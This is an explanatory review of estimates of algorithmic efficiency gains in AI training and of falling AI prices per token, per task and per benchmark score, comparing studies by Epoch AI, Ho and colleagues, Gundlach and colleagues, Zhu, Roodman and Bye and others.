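Distillation uses compute to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's data, and to train the teacher itself. For example, a teacher with 100 billion parameters might be trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters might then learn from it on 1 trillion tokens.

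| What the count includes | FLOP | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Also running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²³ | 4.3 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.46 × 10²⁴ | 24 |

Published training figures usually cover only the first row. If the student matches the teacher's score on some benchmark, it will seem to have needed 20 times less training computation than the teacher, and its inference takes 10 times less computation per token. Anyone who uses the student benefits from the inference saving, but the training saving is real only for a developer who already has the teacher or would have built it anyway.

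Busbridge and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. When they also counted the compute used to train the teacher, a single student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size given ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher is used to train many students or is itself served to customers. These results concern loss in students that learn from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining, so they may not hold for the now common practice of training on a teacher's written reasoning to raise benchmark scores.

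The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes much of the improvement in inference to distillation, but distillation can distort measures of training efficiency even more than measures of inference efficiency. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that the Epoch AI essay describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. That is an apparent training gain of more than 30×, but only a 1.7× reduction in computation per token.

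Distillation affects the two headline rates unequally because the studies behind them selected models differently. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and models compressed after training, while price studies generally include any model that customers can buy. A cheap distilled model can therefore speed up the measured fall in prices without changing Ho and colleagues' training estimate. According to the same essay, however, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress in training efficiency.

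### Reasoning training and the number of tokens

More training can also reduce the number of tokens a task needs. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300, or 14 times fewer. The models trained with more computation are probably larger, so they use more FLOP per token. If model size grew with the square root of training computation, as it roughly does in compute-optimal training, inference FLOP would fall by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 14.

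Reasoning training works differently. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This initially makes models write more, since long chains of reasoning help them solve harder problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's estimate of how increasing this training compares with increasing inference. From charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, Ord inferred that 100 times more inference raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, and that the same improvement from reinforcement learning would have taken about 10,000 times more training. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. The charts had few points and no numbers on the computation axis, and in a smaller experiment a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope of the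 training curve. The comparison also leaves out how often people use the model. If a model answers billions of questions, more training can be worthwhile even when the same improvement requires a much larger increase in training than in inference.

Later training can shorten the reasoning again. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI puts the cost reduction at about 3×, because each token of GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much. A study of prices per token would have shown an increase over those eight months, and a pretraining study would have missed whatever part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

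## Estimates of pretraining efficiency

Estimates of how fast pretraining efficiency improves range from about 2× to 60× a year. The lowest come from controlled experiments on small models, and the highest come from comparisons of recent commercial models. All of the estimates are based on compute measured in FLOP, so chip prices and markups cannot explain the spread.

### Fitted equations and records

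Most researchers work from models that developers have already released. For each model they need the training computation, a measure of performance and a release date. Many then fit an equation to the whole dataset. In its simplest form it is

performance = constant + a × log₁₀(training FLOP) + b × years.

Here a is the gain in score from ten times more computation, and b is the gain from one year of progress at the same computation. A year of progress then raises the score as much as multiplying computation by 10^(b/a). If ten times more computation adds 10 points and a year of progress adds 5, efficiency improves by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

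Other estimates track the least training computation that any model has needed to reach a chosen score. If that record falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, efficiency has improved 10×. Epoch AI built its price trends the same way, so these estimates are the closest match to them.

However, this method is noisy because few models set a record. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this pair implies a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. Fitted equations use much more of the data, but the accuracy of their estimates depends on how well the equation is chosen.

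### Loss on standard texts

Ho and colleagues got their figure of 3× a year from a fitted equation. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, from about 200 papers and some tests of their own, and could use 231 of them. They measured loss on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compares around 90 versions of an extended Chinchilla scaling law by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and checking how well it predicts the missing one. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7× efficiency gain per year. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6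 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. Epoch AI lists a later calculation with updated data that has an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up, by letting the rate change at a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The later rate was higher in every case, but the difference was pronounced only when they placed the change in 2017. Their data were too sparse to rule out a modest acceleration.

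Between 2014 and 2023, the estimated rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000×. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no comparison in the dataset comes close. Over the same years, the actual computation used in large training runs grew about a million-fold, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the performance improvement to this growth.

A more basic problem is that the equation assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any one time. If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest training runs, some of the benefit of their methods will be attributed to computation, making the estimate of a too high and the annual rate too low. If weaker laboratories use large runs to make up for poor methods, the error goes the other way. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues'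 estimate. On a logarithmic scale, nine times slower than 3× a year is 1.13× a year.

### Benchmark scores

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores. A single benchmark can't cover many years, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper led by Anson Ho, solves this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, such that

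score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In a summary for general readers, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the comparison is with chess, where players and puzzles can both have Elo ratings. Two models can be compared even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

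The main analysis found that efficiency improved 6× a year, with 95% intervals from 2× to 50× depending on the model family. Changing only the statistical method, to an ordinary regression on the same scale, raised the central estimate to 20× (7× to 40×). Direct observation of individual models gave about 10×, with cases from 2× to 400×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it fails half the time. Time horizons and training computation have both grown exponentially since 2019. They estimate that efficiency improves 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. In their model, spending on computation drives algorithmic progress, so the time horizon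 grows in proportion to growth in computation. If that is right, the 3× yearly gain would not continue once developers stopped buying more chips.

Benchmark scores can also overstate progress when developers prepare their models for particular tests. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models generalise to some extent.

Post-training also distorts the estimates, because developers rarely disclose how much computation it took. If a study counts only pretraining, a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and another 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning looks twice as efficient as it is. Few estimates exist of efficiency gains in post-training. An appendix to the Epoch AI essay lists gains of 5× to 30× in training computation from individual techniques, and an informal figure of 3× a year that Anthropic gave without explanation. It also lists a one-off gain of about 10× from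 the first reasoning models, but these gave longer answers, so a study of cost per task might find a smaller saving or none.

### Catching up with the leaders

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for models released from 2023 to 2025. At each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. He estimated that efficiency improved 16× to 60× a year, including gains from post-training. The median across scores was 16×, but at one score the line implied 30,000×. Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

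A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the paper's result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficiently trained model is the first to reach a score, the next model to reach it will seem like a huge advance, even if its developer only used methods that other laboratories already had. The commenter expected that leaving these models out would bring the estimate in line with earlier work.

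So the 16× to 60× range probably overstates how fast the best methods improve. It may still fairly describe what happens after someone first reaches a given score, as later developers copy published methods, distil the leader's model and avoid the leader's mistakes. Price trends include the same process, since the first model to reach a score is often expensive.

| Study | Data | Measure | Annual factor | Interval |
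|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%, updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models linked by shared benchmarks | Combined capability score | 6× | 2×–50× (95%, across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis score | 16×–60× | 2×–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |

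Ho reviewed these four studies in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI before settling on the best guess of 10× a year (2× to 50×). One check on the order of magnitude compares two OpenAI models that took about the same computation to train, GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rise in scores with computation among other GPT models can be used to estimate how much more computation the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, which gives an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

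Ho also gives a reason to doubt the estimate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Either the improvement came from something other than design, such as better data, or the same few changes became more valuable as training runs grew.

### Experiments on individual innovations

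Experiments can test these explanations directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which has the same lead author as *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which innovations add up to Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. They took a small modern transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

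Most of the changes gave an efficiency gain of less than 2×. Together with the switch to the transformer, they gave a gain of 7.9× at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the innovations partly duplicated one another. Gains multiply only if their causes are independent, so estimates built up from a list of separate innovations will tend to be too high. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, and the total was still under 100×.

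### Gains that grow with scale

To find the rest, they trained models of different sizes. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language models before 2017. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computation C. If it falls as C^−a for transformers and as C^−b for LSTMs, the computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer, divided by what the transformer used, is

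gain = constant × C^(a/b − 1).

When the exponents a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. But the loss fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs, so the transformers' advantage grew with the size of the training run. LSTMs needed 7.9 times more computation than transformers to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times more to bring it down to 2.5. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

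The other innovation whose value depended on scale was a better balance between model size and data. The 2020 scaling laws led developers to put most extra computation into larger models, and the Chinchilla laws of 2022 corrected this. The correction hardly mattered for small models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this may be one reason it took so long.

Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the results give

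| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Over 2012 to 2023, that is 2.1× a year. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the analysis that gave 2.23× a year and a total of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. The difference between the two totals shows how much they depend on extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold for another five or six powers of ten. In the revised figures, the advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year and training computation grows 4.1× a year, so the advantage becomes about 2.2 times larger with every tenfold increase in computation. If the exponent behind that growth were off by 25%, the total would be wrong by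 a factor of about three.

The LSTM results are also somewhat uncertain, since few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs up. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues used their own data to estimate the transformer's advantage at only 6.6× at 10²² FLOP, compared with 352× here. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ho and colleagues' equation already accounts separately for each year's progress, but they differ so much that relying on either is risky.

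The finding that gains depend on scale matters more than the exact numbers. The gain of 63% a year can come from larger training runs with the same design, without any new ideas. The measured rate also depends on the baseline architecture. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gets more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer is constant at about 2×, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Someone training a model with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen a total gain of perhaps 20× since 2012, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than Moore's Law.

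How much this inflates an estimate depends on how far apart the models are in training computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an invented example to show how an AI company probably measures its own progress. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3×. Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale would have shown a gain of 2.5×. The bias is modest because computation grew only threefold between the two models, whereas it grows by a factor of millions in a study that goes back to 2012.

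### Better data and better models

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data themselves, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Combining a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, for example, shows what better text adds by itself. They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't use loss because models trained on different texts are better at predicting different things.

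Better text accounted for a 12-fold gain over the six years, or 1.5× a year, and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24× a year. The two were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

This rate is close to the 2.1× from the LSTM comparison, but it has different causes. The 12-fold gain from text is well above the roughly 3× that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. Part of the difference may come from how the gain was measured. The 2025 text was selected by a filter trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance, which is likely to help more with benchmark questions than with predicting ordinary text. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They left out synthetic data, text written by other models, which the largest developers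 use heavily.

They caution against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it let developers train at scales where older designs would have broken down or run out of memory. Such innovations do not improve efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and their gains at 10²⁵ FLOP cannot be measured against older designs because none work at that scale.

### Training time on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024, measures progress by training time instead of FLOP. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. Within a year the record was just under three minutes, about 15× faster.

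This rate is much higher than those from the experiments above, but it also includes time saved by keeping the chips busier or using lower-precision arithmetic. The speedrun therefore measures something closer to training cost than to the number of operations. Most of the gain probably came from using less computation, since the training text fell from 10 billion tokens to under one billion. But the original code had plenty of room for improvement, and many people spent months tuning one small model for a single target. Some of their tricks may not work on larger models.

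### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies could settle many of these questions, because they know how much computation their own models took. In late 2026 two of them published part of what they know. OpenAI went first. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

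This does not establish a sevenfold acceleration in efficiency, because larger training runs also reduce loss. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of research and a backlog of unused computation took effect within a few months. The measurements also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that it tested them on only a small amount of text.

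Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Ho and colleagues found the opposite for the years up to 2023, when growth in computation contributed more than algorithmic progress.

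Kaplan's statement supports rapid progress but doesn't give a rate. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A FLOP count for one training run leaves out the experiments that made the run efficient, and much of the recent gain may have come from spending more on them.

The missing number can't be calculated from the loss curve either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Converting this drop into computation requires knowing the lowest loss that training could reach. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for their own transformers, the drop is equivalent to increasing computation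 about 6-fold if the loss could fall to zero, and about 70-fold if it could fall only to 0.15. Both figures would combine efficiency gains with any increase in the computation Anthropic actually used.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better (lower) loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

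## Price records per token and per task

Nearly all price studies start from the list prices that AI companies publish, but their results range from almost no decline to a 900-fold drop per year. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers hold fixed. Some track prices for a tier of the market, such as the most expensive models on sale. Others track the price of a fixed level of performance, either per million tokens or per finished answer.

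### How Epoch AI built its token price trends

The range of 9× to 900× comes from a study by Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI. They used six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics problems, a programming test called HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each benchmark they chose several thresholds, such as the score of the original GPT-4. Among the models that reached a given threshold, they kept each one that was cheaper than all those released before it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the prices. The slope gives the annual rate.

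Each price is a weighted average of the input and output token prices, with input counted three times and output once. GPT-4 originally cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its price in the study is $37.50 per million tokens. The table shows the price series for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond.

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
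|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

From the first model to the last, the price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27× a year. The published rate is 40× a year because it comes from the fitted line, which starts above the actual price and ends below it. Most of the decline happened between November 2023 and May 2024, when the lowest price fell 115-fold, from $15 to 13 cents. Over the next seven months it fell by one more cent.

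Six points are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Leaving out Phi 4 raises the estimate from 40× a year to about 75×. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2× to 800× a year. This interval is only a rough guide, because each record has to be lower than the last, so the points aren't independent.

The threshold is also very low. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Several later models are much better than GPT-4, so the series tracks the price of matching or exceeding GPT-4's performance.

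Epoch AI fitted 21 lines like this one, each with four to nine points. The same few cheap models recur across the lines, and Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, is the last point on nine of them. The median of 50× is therefore based on much less evidence than 21 independent trends would provide.

Phi 4 is the last point on lines at opposite ends of the range. The 900× line follows GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond across four models released over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. One of the slowest lines, at about 9× a year, follows GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, for which the price fell 27-fold in eighteen months, from $3.25 in June 2023 to the same 12 cents for Phi 4. Annual rates calculated from less than a year of data exaggerate such differences, because calculating them means assuming that the fall would have continued at the same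 pace.

The longest line, which is probably the most reliable, tracks the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU. That price fell from $60 in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, which is about 10× a year between the endpoints and 12× a year on the fitted line. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also estimated that the price of a fixed capability falls roughly 10× a year, and it coined the word "LLMflation" for this, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* recounts.

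### List prices by market tier

Prices fall much more slowly when there is no quality threshold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 list prices for input tokens from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers and fitted an exponential curve to the prices in each. R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve accounts for.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Annual factor | R² |
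|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 0.19 |
| Mid | $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 0.31 |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 0.03 |

The price per token of flagship models shows practically no trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which companies launched at very high prices. Someone who always buys the best model has paid roughly the same per token for years, while getting a much better model each time. A quality-adjusted price is meant to account for that improvement, but Du's curves leave it out.

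The tiers also limit how much of a decline the curves can show, because Du defined them partly by price. When a company sells a model as good as last year's flagship for $2, the new model goes into the mid tier, so the flagship curve doesn't show the saving. Du also applied the price limits inconsistently. The mid-tier curve starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit, and Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, although the paper lists GPT-4 elsewhere as a flagship.

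Du estimates that reasoning models were priced at 31.5 times as much per token as other models, but this is the arithmetic mean of four quarterly ratios (83, 19, 0.5 and 23). Their geometric mean is only about 12. The ratio fell below 1 in early 2025 because DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du takes this as evidence that the high prices reflected market power more than cost. Reasoning models also write more tokens, so the price difference per answer would have been larger than the difference per token.

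### An index for the whole market

Economists have a standard way to adjust a whole market's prices for quality. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied it to 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, measuring quality on a single capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

The simplest kind of index follows each model's own price from month to month. This is called a matched-model index, and it misses most of the progress in AI because improvements come from new models. If a company launches a much better model at the price of its old one and leaves the old price alone, a matched-model index records no change. A hedonic index instead fits an equation to all the models on sale,

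log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect,

where the gradient is how much more buyers pay for extra capability. The change in the month effect is the change in price at a fixed level of capability.

On the matched-model index, prices fell only 7% a year. Zhu's main hedonic index fell by a factor of 1.7 a year (0.51 log points), with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4. The average list price rose slightly, so all of the hedonic index's decline came from better models.

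The result depends heavily on how one measures capability. Benchmark scores are noisy, and Zhu tried three ways of allowing for this. Zhu also checked the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones on the capability scale, and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years. That could mean test questions had leaked into the training data of some models. The table gives the annual factors with and without these six benchmarks.

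| Treatment of error in capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible capabilities (main method) | 1.7× (1.1×–2.4×) | 1.4× (0.8×–2.2×) |
| Estimates shrunk towards the average for models of the same age | 2.1× (1.5×–2.9×) | 1.4× (1.0×–2.0×) |
| Estimates taken at face value | 2.4× (1.8×–3.3×) | 1.5× (1.0×–2.1×) |

Removing the suspect benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking on the scale, but it changed the distances between them, and the index depends on those distances. Leaked questions could distort Epoch AI's trends too, and probably more, since each trend relies on a single benchmark. A cheap model trained on the leaked questions can pass a threshold that it would otherwise miss.

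The central estimates are all below 3× a year, so on this evidence the price of a token at fixed quality fell more slowly than training computation did in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Part of the reason is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that buyers looking for a low price wouldn't choose. But Zhu also used a method close to Epoch AI's, tracking the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell only 1.6× a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3× for those above the 75th percentile.

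The measured rate of decline also depends on the period. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Epoch AI's steepest trends come from 2024, when the price of GPT-4-level tokens was falling rapidly. By 2025 these tokens cost about ten cents per million, which left less room for another hundredfold drop.

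List prices may also differ from what customers pay after discounts. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September. The average fell 41% in about six months, a rate of 2.9× a year. Some of that fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, since the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Such switching can lower the average even if prices and models stay the same.

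### From tokens to completed tasks

A price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer when models use very different numbers of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, and in the most extreme case it cost 28 times more.

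Models also differ in how often they succeed, and failed attempts cost money too. Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine the two into a single measure,

cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success.

A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts needs five attempts on average to produce one correct answer, so at 2 cents per attempt, each correct answer costs 10 cents. A model that costs 6 cents per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at 6.7 cents per correct answer. The cost is infinite for a problem that a model can never solve.

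Erol and colleagues borrow the production frontier from economics, where it means the most output obtainable from given inputs. Their frontier is the lowest cost of pass among all available models and a human expert. Because the expert is included, every problem has a finite cost from the start, and a new model lowers the frontier only if its cost of pass is below that of the expert and every older model. Over the year before the paper, the frontier cost of difficult quantitative problems halved every few months.

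The formula assumes the user can recognise a correct answer for free. If someone has to check each attempt, that cost belongs in the numerator. If a check costs $1, the cheaper model costs $5.10 per correct answer and the more reliable one costs $1.18. Even if both models became free, these figures would fall only to $5.00 and $1.11. For work that people must review, reliability matters far more than the price of tokens, and total cost will fall much more slowly than any of the rates in this section.

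### The price of a benchmark score

The newest index of AI prices includes the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $296 two years later. Their essay for Epoch AI summarises *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a longer report by Roodman and Luke Emberson.

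They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates since 2023. According to Zhu, the search covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. It therefore includes savings that don't show up in token prices. A strong new model may reach an old score with almost no reasoning, and so cost less than an older model even at a higher price per token.

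The rate varies with the subject and, much more, with how long ago a model first reached the score.

| What Roodman and Bye measured | Fall per quarter | Annual factor | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13× | 2.6 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7×–10× | 2.0–2.3 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16×–19× | 2.8–2.9 |
| Scores that a model has just reached | 66% | 75× | 4.3 |
| The same scores two years later | 32% | 4.7× | 1.5 |

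Roodman and Bye describe the later pace as half the earlier one, which is true of the quarterly percentages. In log points, the later pace is only a little over a third of the earlier one. They suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

This slowdown helps explain why Epoch AI's two studies disagree. Most of the 2025 trends begin when a well-known model first reached a score and cover less than two years, so they mainly capture the fast early phase. The 900× trend covers only the first seven months. The trend for GPT-3's score on MMLU covers almost three years, and its rate of 10× to 12× is close to the new average of 13×. The trend for WeirdML, Håvard Tveit Ihle's benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, also fits this pattern. Its halving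 time of about two months, or 64× a year, is close to Roodman and Bye's 75× for new scores, and only the most recent models could solve WeirdML's hard programming problems.

Roodman and Bye's main example shows a much faster price decline than their average. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question and that, less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. The price fell by a factor of about 725, or more than 80× a year. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's own data on model capabilities date it to 16 April. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, so the example may name the wrong model or use the wrong starting date. If the April date is right, the annual rate of decline would be even higher.

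They also compare AI with other technologies, and say its price has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computation and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These ratios make sense only on a logarithmic scale. A sixth of 2.6 log points is 0.43, so computation gets about 1.5× cheaper a year, in line with the hardware price-performance estimates above.

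The index may not describe ordinary work well. One reader commented under the essay that real tasks also involve retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly than 13× a year. The example of the $1 check shows how large the difference can be. Benchmarks also have fixed questions with known answers, so Roodman and Bye can choose the cheapest adequate model and setting for each score in hindsight. A customer with a new problem doesn't know in advance which will be adequate, and will often pay for more than they need.

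Zhu tried to build a separate index of cost per task but couldn't establish whether the cost had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Depending on the method, the central estimates range from a fall of 0.6 log points a year to a rise of 0.8, and all the intervals include zero. Zhu has withdrawn a result for cost per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman and Bye's lowest costs, too few to confirm or refute the figure of 13×.

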